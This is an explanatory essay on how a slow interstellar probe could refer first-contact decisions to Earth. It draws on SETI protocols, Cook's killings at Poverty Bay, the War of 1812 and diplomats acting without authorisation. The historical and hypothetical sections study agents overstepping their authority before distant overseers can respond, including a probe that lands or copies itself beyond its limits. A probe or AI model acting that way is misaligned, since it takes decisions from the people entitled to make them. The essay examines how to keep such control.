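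Little has changed since June 2026. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) promised in its press release of 5 June to set up a permanent sub-committee to advise after a detection. In late September, *What Happens After First Contact?* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026) still described this as a commitment. *A New Version of the SETI Protocols* (Denning, Garrett and colleagues, 2026), the summary of a lecture scheduled for 6 October at the International Astronautical Congress in Türkiye, repeats the rule on consultation but announces no procedure. Researchers have drafted guidelines on public communication and on the safety of scientists, but Garrett lists replying among the subjects that still need attention.

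Probes have even less guidance. Baxter (2013), in *Project Icarus*, considered what a craft sent to a nearby star should do if it found intelligent life there. Icarus is a design study that follows on from Daedalus, a 1970s fusion rocket design. Baxter considered such a find unlikely but very important if it happened, and concluded that there was no publicly agreed policy for managing it. He wanted one before any such probe launched, to weigh the benefits of friendly contact against the danger to humanity of hostile contact. The 2026 declaration doesn't include such a policy.

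### How long the decision might take

The 1995 draft is the most detailed plan for reaching a decision. The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space and other organisations would hold meetings, open to every interested state, to discuss whether to send a message, and would try to agree on recommendations by consensus. The UN General Assembly would then consider making the decision itself. Any message would be sent on behalf of all humankind, and the public would see it before transmission.

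*A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications*, the International Academy of Astronautics position paper behind the draft, foresees "extensive discussion, perhaps over a period of many years". Only a member government can put a subject before the UN committee, and the paper expresses doubt that UN bodies would give the matter much attention before a confirmed detection. In *Outer Space*, the United Nations' transcript of the committee's 68th session, the United States urges the committee to modernise its procedures to keep up with changes in space activity.

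The latest revision of the declaration, a nonbinding four-page text, took about four years, which gives some idea of the pace. According to the academy's press release, more than 350 researchers were involved, but that is roughly how many were invited to comment on the August 2025 draft, and 30 responded. The press release also describes a reply as a decision that belongs to all of humanity.

A question from a probe would get far more attention than a draft text did, which might speed things up, but it would also give governments something to fight over. Garrett describes a dispute about ordinary radio detections in which Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan argued that states might try to monopolise communication with the aliens. Jason Wright, Chelsea Haramia and Gabriel Swiney replied that a monopoly was technically and politically unlikely. Their reply is weaker for a probe, because the owner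 can encrypt the probe's reports and only the owner can command it. People who wanted a shared decision would have to insist that the probe sign its reports but not encrypt them, so that anyone with a large enough receiver could read them.

Ten years for D therefore seems possible if people have already agreed on who decides and how. Otherwise, D also includes the time needed to agree on this, and since 1989 they have not managed it. This is the one part of the deliberation they could finish before the question arrives, and a slow probe would give them centuries to do so.

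### Whether the right people will still be there

Referral works only if a competent and legitimate authority exists on Earth when the question arrives. That is reasonable to expect for a fifty-year flight to Proxima, because the probe's first question from the star would arrive about 54 years after launch. If the probe travelled at a tenth of light speed to a star 100 light-years away, its first question from there would arrive 1,100 years after launch.

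Baxter (2010), also in *Project Icarus*, looked at the shorter end of this range. Daedalus was to finish within about a generation, but Icarus might take a century, and Baxter expected major technological and cultural changes in that time. He examined how these would affect the probe's relationship with its ground support, and recommended designing the mission to cope with them as far as possible. Even a century is longer than the League of Nations lasted (26 years) or the UN has existed (81 years).

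If half of all organisations with a duty to answer the probe disappeared every 200 years, each would have an 83 percent chance of still existing when the question arrived from Proxima, and about a 2 percent chance when it arrived from 100 light-years away, after 1,100 years. If their failures were independent, there would be about a 20 percent chance that at least one of ten survived that long. A world war or a collapse of industry would make them fail together, so 20 percent is optimistic.

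Some institutions have lasted that long, the Catholic Church among them. The University of Bologna, which traces its founding to 1088, would need another 160 years or so to match the wait. But these are the survivors, and nobody in 1088 could have predicted which institutions would last. They also had useful work to do every year, whereas an organisation whose only duty is to wait for a message would struggle to keep its staff and budget.

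The history of the SETI Committee, which dates from 1971, illustrates this. The committee has had to set up its post-detection advisory group more than once. The International Academy of Astronautics' *SETI Post-Detection* page describes a subcommittee that replaced an earlier one, and Garrett and colleagues wrote in 2025 of reconstituting it again. That October, the committee couldn't appoint new members because the academy was late with new terms of reference, according to the academy's minutes (International Academy of Astronautics, 2025). All this happened within a single working lifetime, though it did no harm because there was nothing to advise on.

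Technical teams can outlast the governments above them. The cosmonaut Sergei Krikalev was aboard the Mir space station when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and mission control near Moscow kept talking to him and brought him home under a different state. But the controllers, equipment and language stayed the same, and the change took place over months.

Language would also change over a thousand years. English speakers today can't read the English of 1,100 years ago without studying it. The probe's makers can reduce this problem with a fixed data format and a thorough manual, and Earth can teach the probe new languages during the voyage. But someone on Earth would still need to know the old format or be able to work it out again.

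Changes in values are harder to deal with, because it isn't clear that they are a fault. A thousand years ago most societies accepted slavery. If people then had sent out a probe, a ruling from the twenty-first century might have appalled them, and we would say the later ruling was better. Those who want referral for the sake of legitimacy should accept such a ruling, since it is made on behalf of the people alive at the time. But later generations could also be worse, and a probe that obeys whoever holds power on Earth would obey them too. Its makers might reasonably specify a few orders it must always refuse, though they would then be making part of the decision themselves.

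### Sending an order the probe can trust

Sending a ruling would be easier than making it readable at a distant probe. Billingham and Benford calculated the range at which a receiver could read *Cosmic Call 1*, which Alexander Zaitsev sent from a 70-metre dish in Crimea in 1999. An identical dish could read it at 100 bits per second only within three light-years, which is less than the distance to the nearest star.

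But Earth can send a ruling slowly. By the same formula, a probe at Proxima with a four-metre dish and an equally sensitive receiver could read about one bit every six seconds from that transmitter. A ruling of 1,000 bits, around 125 characters of text, would take an hour and a half to receive. At 100 light-years it would take about five weeks.

When the ruling arrives, the probe has to decide whether it is genuine. A forged order could be worse than no order, and the people who lost the vote would have the strongest motive to forge one. Earth can sign its orders as the probe signs its reports, but most signature methods depend on mathematical problems that nobody can yet solve quickly. A large enough quantum computer would break several methods now in common use, and no one can promise that a method chosen at launch will stay secure for a thousand years. Earth could replace the method during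 the voyage, as long as it did so before someone broke the old one.

A different method avoids the mathematics. Before launch, the makers give the probe and an office on Earth identical lists of random numbers, and each number authenticates one order. A forger without the list could succeed only by luck, however powerful their computer. But the method works only if the office survives for a thousand years and keeps its list safe and secret.

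The probe might obey only orders signed by at least five of eight bodies, so that nobody could command it by stealing one key or capturing one office. But if four of the eight disappeared without successors, nobody could ever send it a valid order again. Requiring fewer signatures would make that less likely but also make it easier to seize control of the probe.

The holders could name successors, but then more than one successor might appear. In 1378 the Catholic cardinals elected a pope, and a few months later largely the same cardinals elected another. The Church had two rival popes for the next three decades, and then three, before it settled on one in 1417. A probe under orders to consult the Pope would have received contradictory rulings, and it could not have used signatures to decide which to follow, because the proper electors had chosen each man.

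Present law offers a simpler way to decide, but the decision would not represent all of Earth. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction and control over it. That state could therefore lawfully order the probe to reply while the UN was still consulting, and the order would be genuine. If the makers want the probe to wait for a wider decision, they have to build that requirement into it.

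### Ruling on old facts

People on Earth would decide using old information, which would be older still by the time their decision reached the probe. If they debated for ten years about a planet 100 light-years away, using only the probe's first report, that report would be 210 years old when their decision arrived. Using the reports that came in during the debate would reduce the gap to 200 years.

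How much the delay matters depends on what the ruling is about. A planet's orbit and the main gases in its air would barely change in 210 years, and a world with microbes would almost certainly still have them, but a city's government might change several times. Rulings about a civilization, for which people most want Earth's consent, are therefore the most likely to be out of date.

Earth can partly allow for the delay by making its ruling conditional. It might permit a landing only if the probe still finds no sign of technology on the planet. The probe then has to judge whether that condition holds, so Earth hands back part of the decision the probe had referred.

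A ruling that comes too late for the case that prompted it can still govern later ones, as when a court judgment does little for the person who brought the case but settles the law for others. Suppose a probe 100 light-years away asks in year 0 whether it may land on a planet with microbes, and the planet changes before the answer comes. Earth can broadcast the ruling in every direction in year 110, and it will reach every probe within 100 light-years by year 210. Any probe that finds microbes after that will already have the ruling.

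For those probes, the ruling works as a standing instruction. This defeats part of the purpose of referral, because people on Earth would be consenting to a type of case rather than the specific one the probe faces. It is still better than a rule written before launch, because the people making it would have had at least one real discovery to consider. How much it helps depends on how closely the next living world resembles the last.

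## What happened on Earth when orders took months

Until the telegraph spread in the nineteenth century, government representatives overseas acted on instructions written months or years earlier. When those instructions didn't cover a situation, naval captains and diplomats decided for themselves and explained afterwards. Their journals and letters show how people behave when they cannot consult their governments in time.

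### Cook at Poverty Bay

In August 1768 the British naval officer James Cook sailed for the Pacific in the *Endeavour* to watch Venus cross the face of the Sun and then look for a southern continent. The Royal Navy and the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, paid for the voyage jointly. Shortly before Cook left, the Society's president, James Douglas, Earl of Morton, gave him written "Hints", which appear in full in the National Museum of Australia's *Important advice*.

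Morton wrote that shedding the blood of the people Cook met would be "a crime of the highest nature". He considered them the legal possessors of their lands and said no European nation had a right to settle there without their consent. He thought they could justly try to drive off intruders, including when they were wrong to fear them. Even if they killed some of the crew while opposing a landing, he wrote, the crew would hardly be justified in firing on them before trying every gentler method.

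He suggested several such methods. The crew could shoot a bird or put a bullet through a hut to show what guns did. They could ask for water by holding up an empty jug and pretending to drink. After a first landing, they might leave mirrors and trinkets on the shore, go back to their boats, and watch how people behaved before landing again.

Fourteen months later, in October 1769, the *Endeavour* anchored in a bay on the east coast of New Zealand's North Island. Cook's journal entry for the 9th starts on the afternoon of the 8th because the ship's day began at noon. According to that entry, transcribed online in *Monday, 9th, October 1769* (2011), he went ashore, saw some Māori across a small river, and called in a small boat to ferry him over because he wanted to speak with them. By then the people had gone, and his party walked on towards their huts.

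Four boys stayed behind to mind the boat. Four men came out of the trees towards it, and the coxswain of a second boat fired over their heads. They stopped, but ignored a second shot over their heads. When one of them was about to throw a spear, the coxswain shot him dead.

Cook returned the next morning. *9th October 1769* (2012) includes journal accounts by both Cook and Joseph Banks, the expedition's botanist. About fifty people stayed on the far side of the river. Banks wrote that "we lookd upon that as a sign of fear", so Cook went to the riverbank with only a few companions. The fifty then stood up with weapons in their hands.

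Tupaia, a Polynesian priest and navigator who had joined the ship at Tahiti, spoke to them, and they understood his language. About 20 or 30 of them swam over. Cook's party gave them presents, but they also reached for the visitors' weapons, and one man took a short sword from the expedition's astronomer. Cook ordered his men to fire at the man, who died soon afterwards. The shots wounded three others.

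That afternoon Cook decided to capture some people and treat them well to win their friendship. He had three boats full of men when he saw two canoes coming in from the sea. According to *The Passage from Oteroah to New Zealand*, in John Hawkesworth's authorised account of the voyage, Cook expected the canoes to hold unarmed fishermen whom he could take "without mischief".

According to *James Cook's Journal*, Tupaia called to one canoe that nobody would be hurt, but its crew paddled away. Cook had a musket fired over their heads, expecting them to surrender or jump overboard. Instead, they attacked with whatever they had in the canoe, and his party fired back, killing "two or three" of them. A local history, *Life in Early Poverty Bay*, counts four. In all, between four and six Māori died in about a day.

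Three survivors jumped into the water, the youngest about 10 or 12 years old. The sailors pulled them out, clothed them and treated them kindly. The next morning Cook put them ashore, but they came back to him because they feared falling into enemy hands. Between 150 and 200 armed people gathered across the river, and Tupaia began to talk with them. The three captives laid some of their presents on the body of a man killed the day before. An uncle of one of the captives then crossed the river and accepted gifts. Cook took everyone back to the ship to prevent more quarrels.

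Cook wrote that most humane men who had not been through such things would censure him for firing on the canoe, and that he did not think his reason for seizing it would "at all justify" him. He said he would not have gone near it if he had expected the least resistance, but once the people in it resisted, he was not going to stand still and let them knock him or his men on the head.

### Why Morton's advice did not prevent the killings

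Morton had written that resistance might sometimes be absolutely necessary, and had advised Cook on how to treat the survivors if an "inevitable skirmish" left some people dead. He left Cook to judge when a skirmish was inevitable. Cook could call the canoe fight inevitable once the paddlers fought back, although he had caused it. The shooting over the sword is harder to excuse, since Morton had urged patience even towards people who killed.

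The warning shots failed too. Morton assumed that people would understand a shot as a display of power. On the first afternoon the second warning shot had no effect, and at the canoe the warning shot started the fight. People who had probably never seen a musket could interpret a bang overhead in many ways, and when it came from a boat that was chasing them, they could reasonably take it as an attack.

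Morton had addressed the "Hints" to Cook, Banks and the other gentlemen, but the first person in a position to apply them was a coxswain with four boys to protect and a few seconds to think. Even a telegraph line to London would have made no difference to him. It might have made a difference to the capture, since Cook planned that in advance and Morton could easily have told him not to attempt it. Cook kept Morton's aim of winning people over by mild treatment, but he chose a violent way of getting close enough to treat them that way.

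The deeper problem was that Morton's advice allowed Cook to land. Morton accepted that people might justly resist a landing, yet he advised Cook on what to do after landing "with or without resistance". He also hoped for new branches of commerce and wanted reports on the people's government, religion and tools. Cook had to go ashore for all of these, and for fresh water. Each step towards the people made an emergency more likely, and in an emergency the advice allowed him to shoot. A rule that permits both landing and self-defence permits killing, however strongly it is worded. A rule restricting whether to go ashore would have worked better, and some governments now take this approach to isolated peoples.

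The same problem would arise if a probe's makers told it to do no harm but let it approach whenever it judged it safe to do so. The decision to approach would matter more than anything the probe did afterwards, and it would have time to refer that decision to Earth. Once among the inhabitants, it would make most of its decisions as quickly as the coxswain made his.

### Peace and war out of step

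The War of 1812, between Britain and the United States, shows how delay affects two governments making decisions at the same time. Britain was at war with France and had angered Americans by restricting neutral countries' trade through decrees called Orders in Council. The United States declared war on 18 June 1812, on a nearly party-line vote in Congress, according to Indiana University Libraries' *First steps*. Five days later, Britain repealed the orders in a decree printed as Buller's *At the Court at Carlton House*. Neither government knew what the other had done, and news of the war reached Britain only at the end of July.

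A faster message might have prevented the war if Congress had learned of the repeal before it voted, but the war did not stop when the news arrived. The British government had begun detaining American ships on 31 July but had held back from full reprisals because it expected the United States to withdraw its declaration of war on learning of the repeal. It explained this on 13 October in an order printed in The Gazette, its official newspaper.

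The two commanders on the Canadian border agreed to suspend fighting, but the American government refused to ratify their truce. This account is Britain's, written to justify reprisals, but the fighting did continue. Another major American grievance was that the Royal Navy was seizing sailors from American ships and forcing them to serve. War also creates new reasons to keep fighting. The delay helps explain how the war began, but not why it lasted more than two years.

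Fighting also continued after negotiators had agreed on peace. British and American negotiators signed the Treaty of Ghent, in what is now Belgium, on 24 December 1814. Fifteen days later, on 8 January 1815, American troops under Andrew Jackson defeated a British army at New Orleans. The war was not yet over, contrary to a common claim. The treaty would take effect only when both governments had ratified it, a condition that Britain had proposed to press the Americans into accepting quickly, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *The Treaty of Ghent*.

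Britain ratified the treaty on 27 December, and the ship carrying it left on 2 January. The ship reached New York on 11 February, according to the National Park Service's *War's End*. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously, President Madison signed it on the 16th, and the two sides exchanged copies the next day (the agency's *The Treaty of Ghent* gives the 18th). So the war was still legally in force when the armies fought at New Orleans. They might have held off if they had known of the signing at Ghent, but the treaty did not yet oblige them to.

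Requiring ratification delayed the peace by an ocean crossing, but it gave the United States a real say that it would not have had if the treaty had taken effect on signing. A probe's makers would face the same trade-off in deciding whether an agreement with another civilization should bind Earth only after people on Earth approved it. For a civilization 100 light-years away, that approval would take at least two centuries. Until then, the agreement would bind nobody unless both sides promised to act as though it did.

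### What officials did before and after the telegraph

Britain sent its first resident envoy to Japan in 1859, when a letter home and its reply took more than four months. *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* (Nicholls, 2009) follows three holders of the post, from before and after the telegraph arrived in about 1870.

The first, Rutherford Alcock, promoted himself within two months of landing in Japan. He noticed that the Japanese paid close attention to rank and that his American counterpart outranked him, so he took a higher title and wrote home to explain, offering to resign if he had gone too far. The Foreign Secretary, Lord Russell, confirmed the new rank. Nicholls notes that Russell had little choice, because the Japanese had been dealing with Alcock at that rank for four months.

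In 1863 the Chōshū clan fired on an American merchant ship in the Shimonoseki Straits, and for about a year the straits were effectively closed to trade. Rutherford Alcock, the British minister to Japan, had instructions to protect British trade and avoid a quarrel, and he couldn't do both. He organised a fleet from several nations, which attacked on 1 September 1864 and had won by the 8th. Lord Russell, the Foreign Secretary, had heard of the plan in August. He ordered Alcock home to explain himself and a few days later cautioned him against using force, but neither letter arrived in time.

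When Russell learned the result in late November, he wrote that Alcock had chosen correctly. Alcock had already left for London, thinking he was in disgrace, and learned on arrival that he was considered a success. He had argued in his defence that ministers 14,000 miles away could be forgiven for misjudging events, but that he could not be forgiven for obeying orders he knew to be wrong.

Alcock may well have been right about Japan. But Russell approved the attack after it had succeeded, and he probably would not have written the same letter after a defeat. An authority that learns of a decision only afterwards tends to judge the result instead of the decision, which encourages the next official to take the same gamble.

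The second envoy, Harry Parkes, served before and after the telegraph came. Before it, as acting consul in Canton, he helped push Britain into war with China before London knew what was happening. In July 1875 he feared that Russia and Japan were about to divide Korea, and telegraphed London to urge that the Royal Navy immediately seize Port Hamilton, a Korean harbour. The Foreign Office telegraphed its envoys in Berlin and St Petersburg, who had heard nothing to support the alarm, and ordered Parkes to drop the plan. Nicholls thinks it very likely that Parkes would have gone ahead without the telegraph.

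Nicholls finds that little else changed for thirty years. Telegrams were expensive, operators garbled the coded words, and few people in London knew enough about Japan to send useful orders. When Ernest Satow, envoy from 1895 to 1900, asked the Prime Minister, Lord Salisbury, for guidance, Salisbury told him to attend to commerce and afterwards sent him little. London took control of policy towards Japan only around 1901, when it wanted an alliance. Signals now took hours, but Satow still waited years for directions because nobody in London had made Japan policy a priority. In the terms used for a probe, nearly all of the delay was deliberation time.

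Historians disagree about how far this holds elsewhere. According to Nicholls, Nickles concluded in *Under the Wire* (2003) that the telegraph devastated the independence of diplomats abroad, while Daniel Headrick argued that cost, garbled messages and headstrong officials limited its effect on the edges of empires.

In *Inadvertent Expansion*, the political scientist Nicholas Anderson collected 258 instances of a great power taking foreign territory between 1816 and 2014, and identified who initiated 251 of them. In 55 of the 251 (22 percent), agents on the spot acted without authorisation from the capital, which then kept the territory. Britain gained Singapore this way in 1819, France gained Tahiti in 1842, and Russia gained Tashkent in 1865.

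| Was there a telegraph station in the territory? | Cases | Agents acted without authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| No | 120 | 45 (38 percent) |
| Yes | 131 | 10 (8 percent) |

The difference shrinks to 23 percentage points when Anderson allows for the year, the distance from the capital, wartime and several other factors, but it remains clear. Distance has no detectable effect once he allows for the telegraph, which suggests that capitals lost control because messages were slow, not simply because their agents were far away. But governments may have built telegraph stations first in the places they cared about most, where they would have watched their agents closely anyway.

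Capitals refused to accept some conquests, but Anderson left these out because they rarely leave a record. His 22 percent is therefore the share of successful conquests that began without permission, and does not measure how often agents overstepped. He finds that unauthorised conquests were rarer where they risked trouble with another power, which fits his argument that leaders then had more reason to reject them.

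Fast communication didn't guarantee obedience either. Officers of the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931 and 1932 without the government's authorisation, although Tokyo could reach them by telegraph. The government couldn't easily give the territory back without humiliating the army. Agents at any distance can commit a government to something it didn't authorise, and delay gives them more time to do it. Earth would be in an even weaker position if a probe had already landed, because withdrawing approval wouldn't undo the landing.

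### Astronauts with a 50-second delay

NASA has tested communication delay on astronauts, who normally have constant help from the ground. *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes an experiment in which three astronauts and 18 ground staff carried out ten tasks, six with normal communication and four in which every voice, text and video message took 50 seconds to arrive. Automatic data from the station's systems still arrived without the added delay. NASA's operations managers suggested 50 seconds because it was long enough to study without endangering the station.

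The delayed tasks ranged from weekly cleaning to maintaining a spacesuit. Specialists chose them so that each pairing of critical or routine with new or familiar occurred once. After each task, participants rated their own and the team's performance, and described how stressed they felt and how well they had understood one another. The astronauts also rated their mood and how much freedom they had.

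*Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results, which appeared in a companion paper. The astronauts' reported well-being and the reported quality of communication were significantly lower with the delay, which participants linked to stress and frustration. But only four of the ten tasks were delayed, those four were different jobs from the other six, and the measures were people's own ratings. The astronauts thought there were too few tasks and that some involved too little talking for a delay to matter.

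Other studies have tried longer delays. Karasinski and colleagues found 15 experiments on communication delay that were relevant to spaceflight. In one set of simulated missions on Earth, crews ignored messages from mission control that were out of date or irrelevant to what they were doing. In another, a ground team advised people exploring a Mars-like landscape. The team was less frantic with a longer delay than with a five-minute one, because they knew how little they could influence.

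Longer delays can still hurt performance. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) reported on a 21-day simulation in which controllers finished all their tasks in real time, but only 16.7 percent with a 20-minute delay. People used to working closely together do badly when a delay interrupts them. The possible remedies Karasinski and colleagues list include practice with the delay before the mission, new tools and communication protocols.

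### How a probe's position would differ

Alcock waited more than four months for a reply from London, and Cook was out of reach for most of a voyage of nearly three years. A signal's round trip to Proxima takes about 25 times as long as Alcock's wait, and the round trip to a star 100 light-years away takes about 600 times as long. Alcock knew he would have to answer to Russell, who could end his career. Governments got obedience from their officials partly through this kind of fear and through ambition. At 100 light-years, everyone who gave the probe its orders would be dead before its first report arrived, and a reprimand would mean nothing to a machine unless its makers had designed it to care, so they would have to build in its obedience.

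Unlike Cook's ship, a probe carries no crew, so its makers could forbid it to defend itself without asking anybody to die for the rule. Most of the killing at Poverty Bay fell under the exception for self-defense, which such a ban would remove. The makers might still be reluctant to lose an expensive craft that had taken centuries to arrive, and a wrecked probe could still contaminate a planet.

In other respects Cook's task was easier than a probe's would be. Morton could suggest miming with a jug because everyone gets thirsty, and Tupaia could speak to people whose ancestors had shared his language. Even so, Cook's party mistook people who were ready to fight for people who were afraid. A probe would have no shared body or ancestry to help it interpret the inhabitants, so its first guesses about their intentions could be much worse.

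Almost everything known about these encounters also comes from one side. Cook, Banks and Hawkesworth described Poverty Bay, and British officials wrote most of the letters about Shimonoseki. Nobody recorded what the four men wanted with the boat, or what the three captives told their families. Cook's journal is unusually frank, but it is still his account of his own conduct, and a probe's report would have the same limitation.

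## What a probe can do while it waits

While a probe waits for Earth's ruling, it still has to be somewhere, it needs power and working parts, and the inhabitants may notice it. A holding action can't remove these effects, but it can keep them small enough that Earth still has a real choice when it answers.

### A test for holding actions

A good holding action meets four conditions:

- The probe can undo it, so it can still act if Earth gives permission.
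- It leaves choices open on both sides. Earth can still say yes or no, and the inhabitants can still live as they would have without a visitor.
- The probe can keep it up for the whole answer time, 2d + D. It doesn't know D in advance, so it needs a margin.
- If the probe breaks down partway through, it does no harm.

A probe that has to work for a century may well fail in that time, so the safest ways to wait are those that would continue after it failed. A failed probe doesn't land, mine or build copies of itself, and in a distant, stable orbit it stays where it is. In a low orbit, it eventually falls onto the planet it was supposed to leave alone.

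| Holding action | What it protects | What it costs | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the outer system | The inhabitants and the probe | Sunlight and a clear view | The inhabitants build good telescopes |
| Passive observation | The evidence Earth needs | Safety, if the probe must go close | The inhabitants see the probe |
| Radio silence | Earth's location | Any chance to answer a greeting | The probe has to report home |
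| No landing | Local life | Samples and close study | A low orbit decays |
| No mining beyond repairs | Local resources | Fuel and larger instruments | "Repairs" keep expanding |
| No copying | Earth's control over numbers | A backup | A software fault removes the limit |
| Stopping onward launches | Other star systems | Some delay to exploration | Copies have already left |
| Warning sister probes | Other star systems | Some risk of interception | A false alarm stops them all |
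| Storing records | Evidence that is too large to send | Memory and power | Someone captures the archive |
| Withdrawing | The inhabitants | Fuel and a clear view | The exhaust gives the probe away |
| Self-destruction | Earth's secrets | Everything the probe could still do | It happens by mistake |

### Where to wait

A probe can hold a wide, circular orbit around a star with almost no fuel. People on Earth could easily have missed a probe orbiting the Sun this way, because nobody has observed most of our solar system at high resolution, as Vidal and colleagues point out.

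The drawbacks of waiting near Neptune are a poor view of Earth and little solar power. Freitas (1979) estimated in *Xenology* that making out the works of human civilization from the Moon's distance would take a telescope many tens of metres across. Neptune is nearly 12,000 times as far away as the Moon, so a telescope there would have to be hundreds of kilometres wide. A one-metre telescope could distinguish only features about 3,000 kilometres across, and Earth would be a disk about four dots wide. Sunlight at Neptune is 900 times weaker than near Earth, so a solar panel that delivers 300 watts near Earth would deliver a third of a watt.

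A probe might detect an industrial society by its radio signals, but a pre-industrial society wouldn't emit any. In *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences*, Michaud (2013) asks whether a probe would recognise intelligence in a society that neither transmits nor pollutes its air, and thinks such a society might be undetectable until a probe arrived. The probe may therefore have to go close just to learn that it has something to ask Earth.

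Low orbit gives the best view but fails the test. People can see satellites much smaller than Hein and Baxter's 260-tonne probe with the naked eye just after sunset. They also tracked the planets for thousands of years before telescopes existed, so a civilisation without telescopes might notice the probe too. Once the probe died, drag from the upper atmosphere would bring it down, perhaps with microbes from Earth aboard. For the same reason, NASA has required unsterilised Mars orbiters to have at least a 95 percent chance of staying in orbit for 50 years after launch. Michaud suggests that similar rules for interstellar probes would forbid them to land on a planet that might have life or enter its atmosphere.

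Higher orbits last longer, although a large moon can disturb them. Freitas suggests waiting at one of two relatively stable points on the moon's own orbit, 60 degrees ahead of it or 60 degrees behind. In *Looking for Lurkers* (2019), the physicist James Benford suggests that alien probes might watch Earth from asteroids that share its path around the Sun. A human probe could watch another planet in the same way. It would have a much better view than from the outer system, and nobody without a telescope could see it.

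Wherever it waits, the probe has to tell Earth where it will be when the answer arrives. A beam from a one-metre laser on Earth would be about 170 million kilometres wide at 50 light-years. A probe as far out as Neptune could be 26 times that width from its star, so an answer aimed at the star would miss the probe.

### Holds that leave traces

A flyby probe can't wait for an answer from Earth. Even at 1/300 of light speed, it would cross a system as wide as Neptune's orbit in a little over 100 days, years before an answer could arrive. According to *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019), a craft that slow could probably stop by using a magnetic field to push against the thin gas between the stars, but fast probes probably couldn't stop by any method. If so, the only probes able to wait would take 15,000 years to travel 50 light-years. The fusion rockets other designers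 envision would be faster, if one could be built that carried enough fuel to stop.

Stopping can also make a probe conspicuous. A rocket brakes by firing its exhaust forwards, towards the star it is approaching. In Freitas's plan, a probe arriving at a tenth of light speed starts to brake half a light-year out. At a steady rate, braking would take ten years, and stopping a 260-tonne probe in that time would take hundreds of billions of watts. If the engine used a trillion watts and the exhaust gave off all of it as visible light, a person without a telescope could see it only from within about half the distance between Earth and the Sun. Even if only 1 percent became visible light, a large modern telescope could see it from more than 300 times the distance between Earth and the Sun.

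A probe that stops in the outer system would therefore escape the notice of a pre-industrial society, but perhaps not of an industrial one. In the fullest published plan for such a mission, *A Plan of Operations for a Von Neumann – Bracewell Probe* (2026), Steve Watson similarly thinks an industrial society would almost certainly be able to see the braking, though it probably wouldn't realise what it was. Magnetic braking might also be detectable, because the field could create a shock wave that gives off visible light and X-rays, according to *Novel Technosignatures* (2020), though a ship's shock wave would be faint.

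The referral is another trace. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) includes messages between a starship and its home among the signals that others might intercept. If the probe uses a laser, the inhabitants of the system are among the least likely to intercept its message. A beam from a one-metre mirror would be only about 1,600 kilometres wide after travelling the distance from Neptune to the Sun, so the probe could avoid transmitting when a planet was in line with Earth. Farther away the beam would be millions of kilometres wide, and anyone who detected it would know roughly which way it was going.

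In *The Case for Interstellar Probes*, Freitas (1983) suggests hiding the signal's route with relays in uninhabited systems, dummy broadcasts and encryption. Watson would have each probe report to the probe that built it, so an eavesdropper would learn at most which half of the sky the probe came from. Both methods can lengthen the wait, since a detour that adds five light-years each way delays the answer by ten years.

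Mining an airless asteroid leaves marks that could last for millions of years, and Vidal and colleagues include such marks among the evidence that people could look for in our solar system. The amount of material removed matters less, because an asteroid 100 metres across has a mass of about a million tonnes, roughly 4,000 times that of the whole probe. Repairs would take almost nothing that the inhabitants might one day want.

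Under a rule that allows only repairs, a probe could replace every part in turn, keep the old ones working, and end up with two probes. Its makers could prevent this by limiting the total mass of working equipment to the mass that arrived.

### Copying, warnings and records

A probe can easily stop making copies and start again later, so a ban on copying does well on the test. But the ban gives up what makes self-replicating probes attractive, which is that their makers could explore the galaxy while paying for little beyond the first probe. Freitas estimated in 1983 that a single probe could start a wave that explored the whole galaxy in 1 to 10 million years, with each probe building ten more for eleven generations.

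Michaud thinks nobody should ever give probes this ability. In *Immortal Interstellar Probes*, Wentworth (2018) wonders how we would feel if an alien craft arrived and began harvesting our planets to copy itself, even if it claimed to be peaceful.

A temporary ban on copying would delay exploration much less than a permanent one. If a probe 50 light-years away stopped copying for 110 years, its branch of the exploration would finish 110 years late, which is about a ten-thousandth of the shortest estimate of the total exploration time. Pauses would be shortest near Earth, where the first difficult cases are likely to come up, but at 50,000 light-years one would last at least 100,000 years.

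The ban also means that a failing probe can't build its own replacement. The makers could send two probes to each star instead, which would double the launch cost.

Stopping onward launches does not affect copies that have already left, but a warning might reach them. Light takes about five years to travel between neighbouring stars, so a probe could alert its nearest neighbours long before Earth received its question. They could then keep away from any planet that looked similar. Watson describes related probes that exchange updates all the time.

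If every probe that received a warning stopped work and passed it on, a false alarm from one misread photograph could halt them all until Earth replied. Warnings should therefore include the evidence and expire unless the sender renews them.

The probe should also store what it can't send. A slow link may carry only a summary, and Earth could later ask for particular original images to check it against. But somebody could capture the archive. Freitas saw probes as places to preserve their makers' knowledge and culture for geological ages. A probe that is trying not to reveal Earth should carry much less about home, even though that material would be useful to an Ambassador.

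### Withdrawing and self-destruction

Withdrawing protects the inhabitants from accidents, but the probe should stay in the star system because Earth's ruling will arrive there. It also has to avoid drawing attention as it leaves. *Xenology* includes a story in which a probe departs for Alpha Centauri from just beyond the Moon, and people on Earth can see its exhaust day and night. A small engine that burned for months would attract less attention near an inhabited planet.

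Self-destruction fails the test because it cannot be undone and removes Earth's choices. An Ambassador might destroy itself to keep information about Earth from a captor, but if it mistook a harmless approach for a hostile one, it would do so needlessly.

Self-disposal makes more sense when the probe can no longer maintain its hold. In 2017, NASA steered Cassini into Saturn while it could still control the spacecraft, so that Cassini could never crash into a moon that might have life. A waiting probe could likewise steer itself into the star or a lifeless giant planet before its fuel ran out. A probe already in a stable, distant orbit wouldn't need to.

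### Published procedures

*Xenology* describes an eight-step arrival sequence that Freitas wrote for an alien probe visiting a system like ours. After braking, the probe finds the plane in which the planets move and settles at a distance from the star where water could be liquid. It chooses a planet with water and oxygen, orbits it, looks for technology and sends a report home. If it finds intelligent life, it starts signalling at once. Otherwise it goes dormant and wakes from time to time to look again. Dormancy is a fairly good way to wait, but in this plan the probe uses it only when it has found nobody to contact.

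Wentworth suggests that a probe could report a technological civilization to Earth before trying to contact it, so that Earth could keep its receivers free for that star. In his proposal, the probe doesn't wait for permission to make contact.

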